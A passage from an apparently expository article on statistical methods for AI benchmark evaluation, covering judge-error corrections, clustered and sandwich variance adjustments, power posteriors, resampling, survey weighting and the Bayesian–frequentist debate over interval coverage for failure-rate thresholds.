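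*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the limit of the posterior for cases like this in general. The data determine a region of possible values, and the prior determines how the probability spreads within it. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) points out that once the identified quantity (here, the flagged rate) is known, the data don't revise the prior on the rest.

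Several scorers can sometimes replace human labels. *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence* (McDonald and Hodgson, 2018) simulates three diagnostic tests on the same individuals. Three yes/no results have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. These are enough to estimate the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity, if the tests make their mistakes independently. In the simulations, precise priors gave precise posteriors, but the posteriors were accurate only when the priors were. The independence assumption is hard to defend for AI evaluation. Three language models with similar training may mis-score the same responses, and their agreement would then look like evidence that they are right.

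### Reusing a calibration set

Rogan–Gladen requires the scorer to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration and test responses, but the share of failures can differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the calibration set to be representative of the test responses. If half of the calibration responses in the 2% example were real failures, plain prediction-powered inference would estimate a failure rate of 8.2%, while Rogan–Gladen would still estimate 2%. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations with a true pass rate of 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

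That makes Rogan–Gladen attractive to evaluators with many models to test, since they could label one model's responses and reuse the error rates for the others. Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and found that it can reverse a comparison between models.

Fiedler compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key determines which answers are correct. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration, Fiedler used labels only from Qwen's responses.

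On the 717 biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for both models | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as Qwen only | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |
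| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Mistral Large had wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. In terms of failures, its specificity was 74.6% for Gemma and 98.8% for Qwen. If an evaluator corrects model A's failure rate with error rates from model B, the resulting bias is

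[ f_A × (sens_A − sens_B) − (1 − f_A) × (spec_A − spec_B) ] / J_B.

J for Qwen was 0.38, so dividing by it multiplied the mismatch by 2.6. The formula predicts an overestimate of about 46 points in Gemma's failure rate, which explains most of the actual 52-point error.

PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the lead, and neither of its intervals contains the true lead of 4.8 points. Fiedler used a single random split, so chance differences between the calibration and test questions may account for some of the error.

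Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where the difference was 0.29 and its interval was far from zero. It would not have done so in mathematics, because the interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models' true accuracies in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, but shared calibration with Mistral Large still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the difference at −0.9 points, and its interval contained the true value. A calibration set large enough to justify sharing would probably have to include labels for every model, which removes much of the saving in labels.

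### Why overall agreement isn't enough

A scorer can make different mistakes on the systems it compares, so the comparison can be wrong even if the scorer agrees well with people overall, which is how evaluators often defend it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) illustrates this with *attack success rates*, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that a judge counts as successful. In its example, two systems both produce harmful output in 50% of cases, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are 76% and 84% for the first system and 90% and 70% for the second. The measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the second system look much less safe. With enough test cases, the two systems' credible intervals would both exclude the true rate of 50% and would not overlap.

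*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of whether language models invent facts about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The automatic scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92.4% of 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the model. Each way of prompting had only 48 responses, so that spread could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

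In a larger matched sample of 300 cases, telling a model that it surely knew the answer seemed to raise the rate of invented claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. According to the reference rater, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The result therefore depends on the scorer, but the experiment doesn't establish the true rate, because the reference rater was itself a language model.

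For another comparison in the same data, Crayton tried a Rogan–Gladen correction with 48 calibration responses per condition. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Scoring all the matched cases with the reference rater gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

Arawjo examined how often uncorrected judge scores produce a statistically significant difference between conditions that people would rate the same. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, this happened most often when a standard measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge's scores have little random noise, so a test easily detects even a small bias. For pass/fail scores, closer agreement made false findings less common, but under strong bias, a judge with a Cohen's kappa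 of 0.81 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) still produced them in about 37% of simulations.

Arawjo also found a real case, in 860 essays by students learning English. Two trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.47). The average scores from six language models did (p = 0.00019), even though their agreement with the raters was 0.66, or "substantial". After a prediction-powered correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo then repeated the correction with 300 different random choices of those essays. The result was significant in 5.0% of the repeats, as expected from a 5% test if there is no real difference.

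### What counts as a failure

Human labels can correct a scorer only if people agree on what a failure is. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies of attack success rates seldom define this clearly. They examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that included ordinary questions, such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of its ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such questions gets a high failure rate even if the scorer detects compliance perfectly.

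Studies also use different rules for combining attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The 89% was roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% was based on one response per request. A request that produces harmful output 1% of the time would count as a success 98% of the time under the first rule and 1% of the time under the second. The two percentages measure different things, so narrower intervals around them would not make the comparison meaningful.

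Counting a request as a failure if any attempt fails also increases false alarms. Suppose a model never fails and the scorer has a specificity of 97%. If the scorer's mistakes are independent across attempts, it flags at least one of ten attempts for 26% of requests. With 392 attempts, it flags practically every request.

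## Can the posterior be corrected to reach its stated coverage?

Corrections for scorer errors move the centre of an interval. When the centre is right and only the width is wrong, only the width needs to change. Qiu corrected it by multiplying the width of ordinary intervals by the square root of a design effect. Several other corrections start from the posterior, and all are designed to match the sandwich variance V/(nD²), which is the real variance of the estimate over repeated evaluations.

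### Replacing the posterior

The most direct correction is to discard the posterior's spread and report a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, with variance V/(nD²), using estimates of V and D. In large samples, this distribution's 95% interval contains the pseudo-true value θ* about 95% of the time if the estimate of V is accurate.

Coverage is a frequentist aim, and a Bayesian may not care about it. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, instead justified the replacement by its effect on *risk*, the average loss of a decision rule over repeated data sets. Müller showed that in large samples, inference about θ* generally has lower risk if the analyst uses this artificial normal posterior instead of the original one.

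For example, suppose an evaluator must name a single pass rate that a customer can rely on, and overstating the true rate is 19 times as bad as understating it by the same amount. The best choice is the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability. If V/D is 7.66, then under the original posterior that value is only 0.59 real standard deviations below the estimate, when it should be 1.64 below. The average loss is 4.0 with the original posterior and 2.1 with the corrected one, in units of the real standard deviation.

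How much the correction helps depends on the loss. Under squared error loss, the best choice is the posterior mean, which the correction does not change. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) make this point about regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In their experiments, the sandwich correction would have done no better than standard Bayes when judged by squared error.

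### Computing V over sources

For a single pass rate, a sandwich variance computed item by item does not correct the posterior. The squared score equals the curvature for every pass and every failure, so the estimates of V and D equal each other for any list of results, even if every result has been duplicated.

An estimate of V reflects dependence between items only if the evaluator computes it from the total score for each source, as the clustered standard error does. A program that receives one row per item without source labels can't do this, so it will report that the binomial model is fine however strongly the items are related. Every correction that estimates the spread from the data has the same problem.

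### Raising the likelihood to a power

A *power posterior* keeps the prior and the shape of the likelihood but gives the data less weight. It is proportional to

likelihood^η × prior,

where η is a positive number, usually below 1. (Other names are *tempered* and *fractional* posterior, and η is often called the learning rate.) Raising the likelihood to a power multiplies its logarithm by η. The peak stays at θ̂, but the curvature becomes ηD, so the posterior variance becomes 1/(nηD). As Bochkina points out, for one parameter this equals the sandwich variance when

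η = D/V.

For pass/fail data with a Beta(a, b) prior, the power posterior is Beta(a + ηs, b + η(n − s)), so each item counts as η items. When items are related, η is 1 divided by the design effect.

The evaluator can't choose η by putting a prior on it and updating on the data. Any observed sequence of passes and failures has probability below 1, and raising that probability to a smaller power always brings it closer to 1, so the update would favour η = 0, which ignores the data. The right η also depends on its purpose. Bochkina describes a method that picks the η under which earlier observations best predict later ones, but that η may not give correct coverage. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares several ways of choosing η.

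### 80 passes from ten templates

Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 items, and the items are ten versions of each of ten templates. If the intraclass correlation is 0.74, as in Qiu's pilot data, the design effect is 7.66 and η is 0.13. The 80 passes then count as 10.4 and the 20 failures as 2.6. With a flat prior, the posterior changes from Beta(81, 21) to about Beta(11.4, 3.6).

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
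|---|---|---|---|
| Original posterior | 79.4% | 4.0 points | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| Normal with sandwich variance | 80.0% | 11.1 points | 58.3% to 101.7% |
| Power posterior, η = 0.13 | 76.0% | 10.7 points | 52.4% to 93.2% |

The normal replacement can extend above 100%. The power posterior can't, but it has a lower mean because the prior now has more weight. The flat prior's extra pass and extra failure were two items out of 102 and are now two out of about 15. With the Beta(10,10) prior of the evaluator who expected a pass rate around 50%, the mean would fall from 75.0% to 61.8%.

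This is reasonable if the 100 items carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, since a prior should matter more when there is less evidence. But an evaluator who chose a prior expecting 100 items to outweigh it should reconsider that choice.

The table also treats the design effect as known. An evaluator who estimates it from these ten templates alone has only ten totals to use, so coverage will fall below 95%, as with clustered standard errors.

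A power posterior is especially useful when a test finds no failures, provided that η comes from outside the test data. In the earlier case of 300 refusals on ten rewordings of each of 30 templates, the model responds the same way to every rewording of a template, so the design effect is 10 and η is 0.1. The posterior for the failure rate is then Beta(1, 31), with a 95% upper bound of 9.2%, the same as for 30 independent requests. This η could not have been estimated from the data alone, because when every result is a pass, the templates don't differ and a sandwich variance estimated from them is zero.

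### More than one parameter

A single power can't correct two parameters that need different amounts of widening. Suppose a benchmark has two categories with equal numbers of items and similar pass rates. Items in the first category are independent, while those in the second have a design effect of 4. Correct coverage requires η = 1 for the first category and η = 0.25 for the second. Bochkina reviews a rule from Holmes and Walker that averages the information, which gives η = 0.625 here. The interval for the first category is then 26% too wide, with 98.7% coverage, and the interval for the second is 37% too narrow, with 78.5% coverage. Another rule in the same review matches only the direction in which the estimate is most precise, so it would give η = 1 and leave both intervals unchanged. An evaluator who wants at least 95% coverage for both categories must use η = 0.25, which makes the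 first category's interval twice as wide as necessary.

Most software represents a posterior by several thousand random draws, and the alternative is to move these draws. For one parameter, the analyst multiplies each draw's distance from the centre by the ratio of the sandwich standard deviation to the posterior standard deviation. For several parameters, the ratio is replaced by a matrix that can stretch each direction by a different amount and change the correlations. Bochkina says that a version of this method, *curvature adjustment*, seems to work in practice and doesn't require independent data, but that nobody has yet given it a decision-theoretic justification.

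Stretching can push draws below 0% or above 100%. In the ten-template example the ratio is 2.8, so a draw at 87% would move to just above 100%. Stretching the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this.

### Bagging and bootstrap posteriors

It is also possible to get the sandwich variance without a formula, by resampling. A *bagged posterior* takes three steps:

1. Draw M observations from the data with replacement.
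2. Compute the ordinary posterior for that resample.
3. Repeat many times and average the resulting posteriors.

The average is wider than a single posterior because it combines two kinds of spread. Each posterior has its own variance, 1/(nD) if M = n, and the centres vary between resamples with variance V/(nD²). For c = M/n, the total is

[1/D + V/D²] / (cn).

At c = 1, the bagged posterior's variance is always larger than the sandwich variance, so the interval is too wide. It is only 6% too wide when V/D is 7.66. When the model is correct, it is 41% too wide and has 99.4% coverage, whereas the ordinary posterior would have had the stated coverage. Setting c to 1 + D/V removes the excess width but requires estimating D/V, as the power posterior does.

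Fan and colleagues extend bagging to *variational Bayes*, a fast approximation that replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. The usual version treats all parameters as independent and tends to understate uncertainty. They prove that averaging these approximations over resamples adds a full sandwich term to the variance, which recovers correlations between parameters that each approximation leaves out. The variances still need adjustment, and with a correct model and c = 1 they are twice as large as they should be. The method could be useful for large hierarchical models of benchmark results, where refitting the exact posterior hundreds of times would take too long, but the theorem assumes independent observations from one distribution.

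The *loss-likelihood bootstrap* generates parameter values without using Bayes' rule. It gives the observations random weights that add up to 1, finds the parameter that maximises the weighted likelihood, and repeats this with new weights. The weights come from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every combination equally likely. Bochkina reviews a proof by Lyddon, Holmes and Walker that the resulting values have the sandwich variance in large samples, if there is a unique best-fitting parameter and the likelihood is smooth enough.

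For a pass rate, the weighted maximum is the total weight of the passes. With one weight per item, this total has exactly a Beta(s, n − s) distribution for s passes in n items. For 80 passes in 100 items, the method therefore gives Beta(80, 20), which is almost the same as the posterior it was supposed to correct. The evaluator has to give one weight to each source instead. With J equal-sized sources, the variance then averages (J − 1)/(J + 1) of the correct value, so with ten templates as the sources, the standard deviation is still about 10% too small.

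The method has no way to include a prior. Bochkina notes one attempt to add a penalty based on the prior, but by its authors' heuristic argument, the penalized version approximates the ordinary posterior and loses the sandwich variance.

### The infinitesimal jackknife

Resampling the data means refitting a complicated Bayesian model for each resample, but the *infinitesimal jackknife* needs only one fit. It measures how much the posterior mean of some quantity g would change if one observation counted slightly more. Slightly increasing the weight of observation i multiplies the posterior by a small power of that observation's likelihood, so the rate of change in the mean of g is the posterior covariance between g and the observation's log-likelihood. This covariance can be computed from the posterior draws that the fit already produced.

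Luo and Ji (2026), in *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, set out the procedure for N independent observations. For each one, calculate

I_i = N × covariance over the draws of (log-likelihood of observation i, g).

The squared standard error is then the sum of (I_i − Ī)² divided by N(N − 1), where Ī is the average of the I_i. For grouped data, N is the number of groups, and each log-likelihood is for a whole group. With equal-sized groups and a single pass rate, I_i is approximately the group's pass rate minus the overall pass rate, so the method again gives a clustered standard error, with a small adjustment for the number of groups.

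The following table applies the large-sample formulas to the ten-template example. The real standard deviation is 11.1 points.

| Method | SD, one unit per item | SD, one unit per template |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with sandwich variance | 4.0 points | 11.1 points |
| Power posterior, flat prior | 4.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Bagged posterior, c = 1 | 5.7 points | 11.8 points |
| Loss-likelihood bootstrap | 4.0 points | 11.1 points |
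| Infinitesimal jackknife | 4.0 points | 11.1 points |

Luo and Ji recommend routinely computing the jackknife alongside the posterior standard deviation, and trusting the posterior standard deviation when the two agree. For a single pass rate, this is safe only if the evaluator groups the items by source, because the two always nearly agree when the jackknife treats each item separately.

Luo and Ji tested the method in simulations modelled on social science data. They fitted normal models to data with heavy tails and unequal variances, and generated 300 or 400 data sets for each setting. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

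| Quantity | Data | Posterior SD | Jackknife | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two regression slopes | 1,000 observations | 58% | 94% | 93% |
| Share of variance between five groups | 600 observations | 84% | 92% | 93% |
| Intraclass correlation | 40 clusters of 5 | 83% | 73% | 79% |
| Intraclass correlation | 120 clusters of 5 | 78% | 81% | 83% |

When the model was correct, all three methods had coverage of 93% to 97% for the product of slopes. The jackknife was 3 to 28 times faster than the bootstrap. With 40 clusters, however, the jackknife made coverage of the intraclass correlation ρ worse than it was without correction, and coverage was still inadequate with 120 clusters. This is a problem for an evaluator who wants an interval for ρ, because many benchmarks have far fewer than 40 sources.

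These percentages also somewhat overstate how well all three methods perform, because Luo and Ji counted an interval as successful if it contained the average estimate over all the simulated data sets. Their test therefore measures only width and would not detect an estimate that is systematically too high or too low.

### Weighted data

Survey statisticians also correct posteriors for samples that overrepresent some kinds of people or institutions. They weight each observation to restore the population's mix, and in a Bayesian analysis the weight multiplies the observation's log-likelihood. Savitsky and Toth proposed the resulting *pseudo-posterior* for surveys in 2016. It has the same structure as a power posterior, but with a separate power for each observation.

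An evaluator could use weights to estimate a pass rate for real traffic. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are drawn at random from one kind of request and half from another, but 90% of actual requests are of the first kind. Each item of the first kind then gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each item of the second kind gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the model passes 95% of the first kind and 75% of the second, the posterior concentrates at 93% instead of the benchmark average of 85%.

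Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, describe this as a change of target. The weights replace the distribution that produced the data with the one the analyst cares about, and θ* becomes the best-fitting value for that target distribution. They estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish a large biased sample from a small representative one. Every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the biased sample, so weighting cannot make up for a type of request that the benchmark leaves out.

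Weighting corrects the posterior's centre but not its width. Thomas and colleagues prove that the weighted posterior becomes normal with the usual curvature-based variance, whereas the estimate has a sandwich variance, which can be larger or smaller. With 200 independent items in the traffic example, the posterior's standard deviation is 1.8 points and the estimate's is 2.0, so a 95% interval has about 92% coverage. The *effective sample size*, a common summary, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 122, which would suggest a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That is too large because the heavily weighted items also have the least variable results. Thomas and colleagues also treat the weights as known once the classifier has estimated them, so the posterior leaves out the error in those estimates.

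JoonHo Lee (2026), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts*, measured how much a sandwich correction helps in a weighted hierarchical model. The data are from a survey of 6,785 American childcare centres and record how many of each centre's children are under three. Lee sums the weighted scores over 415 sampling clusters to get V, then stretches the posterior draws to match the sandwich variance. A simulation based on the survey had three scenarios, each with 200 data sets. For nominal 90% intervals, coverage was:

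| Quantity | Unweighted | Weighted, uncorrected | Weighted, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effects of local poverty | 89% to 93% | 53% to 81% | 82% to 88.5% |
| Similarity of children within a centre (log κ) | 90.5% to 92% | 23% to 64% | 57% to 76.5% |
| Standard deviations between states | 77% to 98% | 0% to 8% | 0% to 8% |

For the average effects, the correction recovers most of the lost coverage. In the scenario closest to the real survey, the corrected standard errors were still about 13% too small, which Lee attributes to the limited number of clusters. The intervals for κ, which has the same role as d in the beta-binomial model for benchmark items, remained poor mainly because the estimate of κ was biased.

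The last row has no correction because individual observations don't contribute scores for the variation between states in this model. Widening the intervals would not have helped much anyway, since the weighted analysis overestimated the between-state standard deviations by 69% to 110%. Lee recommends reporting unweighted intervals for these standard deviations. An evaluator who weights items to match real traffic could have the same problem with the variation between sources.

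The unweighted analysis looks best in the table because its model was correct. In a further simulation, Lee used a model that left out real differences between states in the effect of poverty. Coverage of the average effects then fell to 0.5–30% for the unweighted analysis, compared with 67.5–79% for the corrected weighted one.

*Coherent and robust Bayesian inference under informative sampling via sample-level weight models* (Morikawa, Kim and Chang, 2026) applies the loss-likelihood bootstrap to a weighted score, which gives the intervals the sandwich variance without a separate correction. The estimate stays centred on the truth even if the weight model is wrong, although the variance can get worse. The paper's guarantee assumes that the survey selects each unit independently, so it doesn't cover a benchmark that takes twenty tasks from one repository.

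None of these recent papers tests its correction on AI benchmark results. Luo and Ji use only simulated data, Lee studies childcare, Thomas and colleagues analyse prostate cancer records, and Morikawa and colleagues use Canadian workforce data. Fan and colleagues fit neural networks as statistical models but don't estimate their pass rates. The closest evidence for benchmarks is still Qiu's work on widened intervals, which used the same variance ratio. The widened intervals restored coverage for single attempts but not for pass@16.

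### Freedman's objection

David Freedman argued against this approach in 2006, in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*. He argued that the sandwich adds little when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may repair the variance, but the parameter probably means nothing, so an accurate standard error for it is of little use. Müller's result doesn't answer this objection, because the decisions it improves are about that same parameter, θ*.

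Freedman allowed that such parameters might still serve as descriptive statistics, and an average pass rate is one. When sources are a random sample, θ* is the probability that the model passes a randomly chosen item, whether or not items from the same source are related. This is usually the quantity the evaluator wants. The first half of the objection doesn't fit related items either. In the ten-template example, the binomial model describes each individual result correctly, but its standard error is too small by a factor of 2.8.

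Miller gives a more general version of this reply for *composite likelihoods*, which multiply together correct distributions for parts of the data and ignore how the parts depend on one another. Miller shows that under fairly general conditions, the resulting posterior concentrates at the true parameter, but its coverage is typically wrong unless the analyst adjusts the posterior. The binomial likelihood for related items is a composite likelihood, so correcting only the posterior's width makes sense here.

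The objection is much stronger when the analyst adds structure. In the earlier example of one- and two-step tasks, the posterior concentrates at 82%, which is not the pass rate for either kind. Because V/D is 0.96 in that example, a sandwich correction would barely change the interval and would not reveal that anything was wrong.

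## Does a credible interval need frequentist coverage?

All the corrections to a posterior's width assume that frequentist coverage is worth having, which statisticians have long disputed. The dispute often makes no practical difference. James Berger points out that Ronald Fisher, Harold Jeffreys and Jerzy Neyman all accepted the same 95% interval for the mean of normal data and disagreed only about what the 95% meant. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this agreement to any pass rate, provided the model is correct and the data include plenty of passes and failures. When failures are rare or the model is wrong, the Bayesian and frequentist intervals differ, and an evaluator has to choose between them.

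### What each school promises

Subjective Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief. According to Rubin's *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* (2019), Leonard Savage, Dennis Lindley and Bruno de Finetti cared about conditioning correctly on the observed data under a particular model, not about how a method performs in repeated samples. On this view, a 95% interval describes what a person with this prior and model should believe after seeing these results, and does not guarantee anything about other results that might have occurred.

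Frequentists require an interval to have coverage, however it was produced. Neyman (1977) describes an exchange in which an authority on subjective statistics declared confidence intervals discredited, and a practising statistician replied that they met certain needs of applied work. A frequentist can still compute a posterior and use it only to produce intervals. Much of the work that Bochkina reviews aims to alter the posterior so that it behaves like the ordinary one when the model is right and gives the best available frequentist inference when the model is wrong.

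Calibrated Bayesians use both Bayesian and frequentist methods. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that an applied Bayesian's tools should include frequency calculations. Little (2005), in *Calibrated Bayes*, built on this by proposing Bayes' rule for inference under a given model and frequentist methods for developing and assessing the model. Gelman (2026), in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, likewise describes Bayesian statistics as a framework for producing inferences and frequentist statistics as one for evaluating them.

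Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, uses a small example to show that coverage alone is a weak requirement. Two independent measurements of θ are each equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If they differ, the analyst reports their midpoint, and if they agree, the analyst reports their common value minus one. This procedure is right 75% of the time overall, but it is always right when the measurements differ and right only half the time when they agree. An analyst who reports 75% confidence after seeing the data ignores which case occurred. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gives 100% when the measurements differ and 50% when they agree.

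Little gives an example closer to ordinary practice. Seven normal measurements have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the usual 95% interval for the true mean is 1 ± 0.92. If the analyst learns that the true standard deviation is 1.5, the interval becomes 1 ± 1.11. If the analyst learns only that it is at least 1.5, the interval should be wider still, but the only interval Little knows of with exactly 95% coverage is the original 1 ± 0.92. The Bayesian interval, using a conventional prior restricted to standard deviations of at least 1.5, is 1 ± 1.45.

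### Coverage at one rate and coverage on average

Rubin describes evaluating an interval with a table that has one column for each possible truth. The analyst simulates many data sets under each truth and records how often the interval contains that truth. A strict frequentist wants a 95% interval to have at least 95% coverage in every column. A Bayesian weights each column by its prior probability. If the prior and model are the ones that generate the data, the weighted average is 95%, but coverage in individual columns can be far from 95%.

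With 100 independent requests and a flat prior, the usual 95% credible interval for the failure rate has exactly 95% coverage when averaged over the prior, as in the main simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. Coverage at a fixed failure rate can be lower. It is 92% at a true rate of 1% and 82% at 0.2%. Below 0.025% it is zero, because the interval runs from 0.025% to 3.6% when no request fails, and any failure raises the lower end.

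The average barely reflects this because a flat prior puts only 0.025% probability on failure rates below 0.025%. A very safe model may have a failure rate in that range.

Berger cites John Hartigan's result that, in smooth problems, the coverage of the equal-tailed credible interval at a fixed true value differs from its stated level by an amount of order 1/n, for essentially any prior that allows every value. Failure counts are too discrete for the error to be this small, because one more failure moves the whole interval.

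Gelman doesn't think a Bayesian needs to worry about the worst column. In a comment under the same post, he lists checks a Bayesian should care about, such as coverage at particular reasonable parameter values, coverage averaged over a distribution other than the prior, and coverage under a different model for the data. For a refusal test, reasonable values would include failure rates of 0.1% and 1%, and average coverage over all rates from 0% to 100% would be a poor guide to coverage at those values.

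### What Kleijn's theorem adds

Average coverage limits how often an interval can miss within a region of parameter values. If the interval misses with probability a on average over the prior, and the region has prior probability b, then the average miss rate within the region is at most a/b. With a = 5% and b = 0.025%, this bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless. The bound is informative for such a small region only if a is much smaller than b.

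Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, builds a general theorem on this idea. The construction has three steps:

1. Around each parameter value, choose a neighbourhood that may shrink as the data accumulate. Let b be the prior probability of the neighbourhood around the truth.
2. Compute a credible set with level 1 − a, where a shrinks faster than b.
3. Enlarge the set by adding every value whose neighbourhood touches it.

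The enlarged set misses the true value only if the original set contains no point in the true value's neighbourhood. If the data came from a parameter drawn from the prior within that neighbourhood, the probability of this would be at most a/b, which tends to zero. Because the data come from the true value instead, Kleijn adds a condition called *remote contiguity*. It requires that events whose probability shrinks fast enough under the neighbourhood's average distribution also become improbable under the true distribution. The enlarged set's coverage at the true value then tends to 100%.

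This matters most for models with infinitely many parameters, such as one that lets item difficulties follow any distribution. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem often fails for these models, and David Freedman concluded that anyone who wants coverage from them must compute it. Kleijn regards the theorem as a refutation of Freedman's conclusion.

The theorem is less useful for a benchmark report because the credible level and the coverage both go to 100%, so it doesn't produce a 95% interval with 95% coverage. It also assumes that the model contains the true distribution, so it doesn't correct a binomial analysis that treats related items as independent.

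### A 1% failure threshold

Suppose a developer may deploy a model only if its failure rate on harmful requests is below 1%. The evaluator sends 300 independent requests, the scorer makes no mistakes, and the evaluator approves the model if the flat-prior 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below 1%. The model passes only if it has no failures, which gives a bound of 0.99%. One failure raises the bound to 1.57%.

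A frequentist can defend the rule without a prior on the model's failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes 4.9% of the time, and worse models pass less often. But the rule also rejects a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% in 26% of tests.

A subjective Bayesian asks how probable it is that the failure rate is below 1%. With a flat prior and no failures, the answer is 95.1%, so the two approaches agree. But suppose the developer adopts a Beta(1, 999) prior for the new model because its earlier models failed about once in 1,000 requests. That prior gives a 99.996% probability that the rate is below 1% before any testing. After six failures in 300 requests, an observed rate of 2%, the developer would still be 97% sure that the true rate is below 1%.

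This analysis is coherent, and the earlier models may be good evidence, but a regulator need not share the developer's prior. If the regulator approved whenever the developer was 95% sure, a model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 61% of the time. A calibrated Bayesian would run that calculation before the test and conclude that the prior is too confident for this purpose, unless the evidence behind it is very strong.

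This seems to me the wrong place for a purely subjective interval: the people who bear the risk did not choose the prior.

Müller's risk argument gives even Bayesians who don't care about coverage a reason to want intervals of the right width, but it doesn't show whose prior they should use.

### One model or hundreds

Coverage describes repeated tests, but the developer will test this model once. Berger separates two meanings of repetition. *Procedural frequentism* refers to imagined repetitions of the same problem, with the same unknown rate each time. *Empirical frequentism* compares a method's average reported accuracy with the accuracy it achieved across real uses on different problems. Berger finds the empirical version more compelling and says that Neyman repeatedly gave it as the motivation for frequentist methods. Rousseau (2023), discussing Berger's paper, also finds the empirical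 criterion in Neyman's 1977 article.

For a single model, the evaluator could draw another 300 requests from the same pool, so the imagined repetition has a clear meaning. The empirical version needs a population of similar tests. StatFunGen's *Bayesian versus Frequentist* quotes a 2025 remark in which Rubin describes the frequentist as choosing procedures that work well across a population of situations, then treating the current situation as a random draw from it. Someone has to decide whether that population is this developer's models, all recent models or something else, and the test results don't help with that choice.

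An institute that tests hundreds of models produces a real population of intervals. Berger shows that if each interval has 95% coverage at every true rate, about 95% of the institute's intervals will contain the true rate in the long run, whatever mix of models it tests. He imagines a program that reports 90% confidence on average while only 70% of its intervals contain the truth. He argues that even a subjective Bayesian should accept that something is very wrong with this program, perhaps because its users supply priors that are too concentrated.

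Even when the bounds have good coverage, many of the approved models can be unsafe. Suppose the institute applies the 300-request rule to 400 models, of which 300 have a failure rate of 1.2% and 100 have a rate of 0.5%. On average, the rule approves 8 of the unsafe models and 22 of the safe ones. About 98% of the institute's upper bounds are correct, yet 27% of the models it approves have failure rates above the threshold. Berger makes the same point about hypothesis tests, where the share of rejections that are wrong depends on the 5% error rate, the power of the test, and how many null hypotheses are true.

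A Bayesian whose prior matched this population would give each approved model a 27% probability of being unsafe, and would be right on average. Under the flat prior, that probability is 4.9%. An institute with good records could estimate the population from its earlier tests and report the resulting probability next to an interval with known coverage. This works only if new models resemble the old ones.

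### Checking and expanding the model

Many Bayesians would rather fix a wrong model than adjust its posterior. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that Bayes' rule can only redistribute belief among the possibilities in the prior. An analyst who suspects that all of them are wrong has to compare the fitted model with the data, a check that is not part of Bayesian updating.

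Their main tool is the *posterior predictive check*. The analyst draws a parameter value from the posterior, simulates a new data set of the same size and structure, and repeats this many times. If some feature of the real data is rare among the simulated sets, the model has failed to reproduce that feature.

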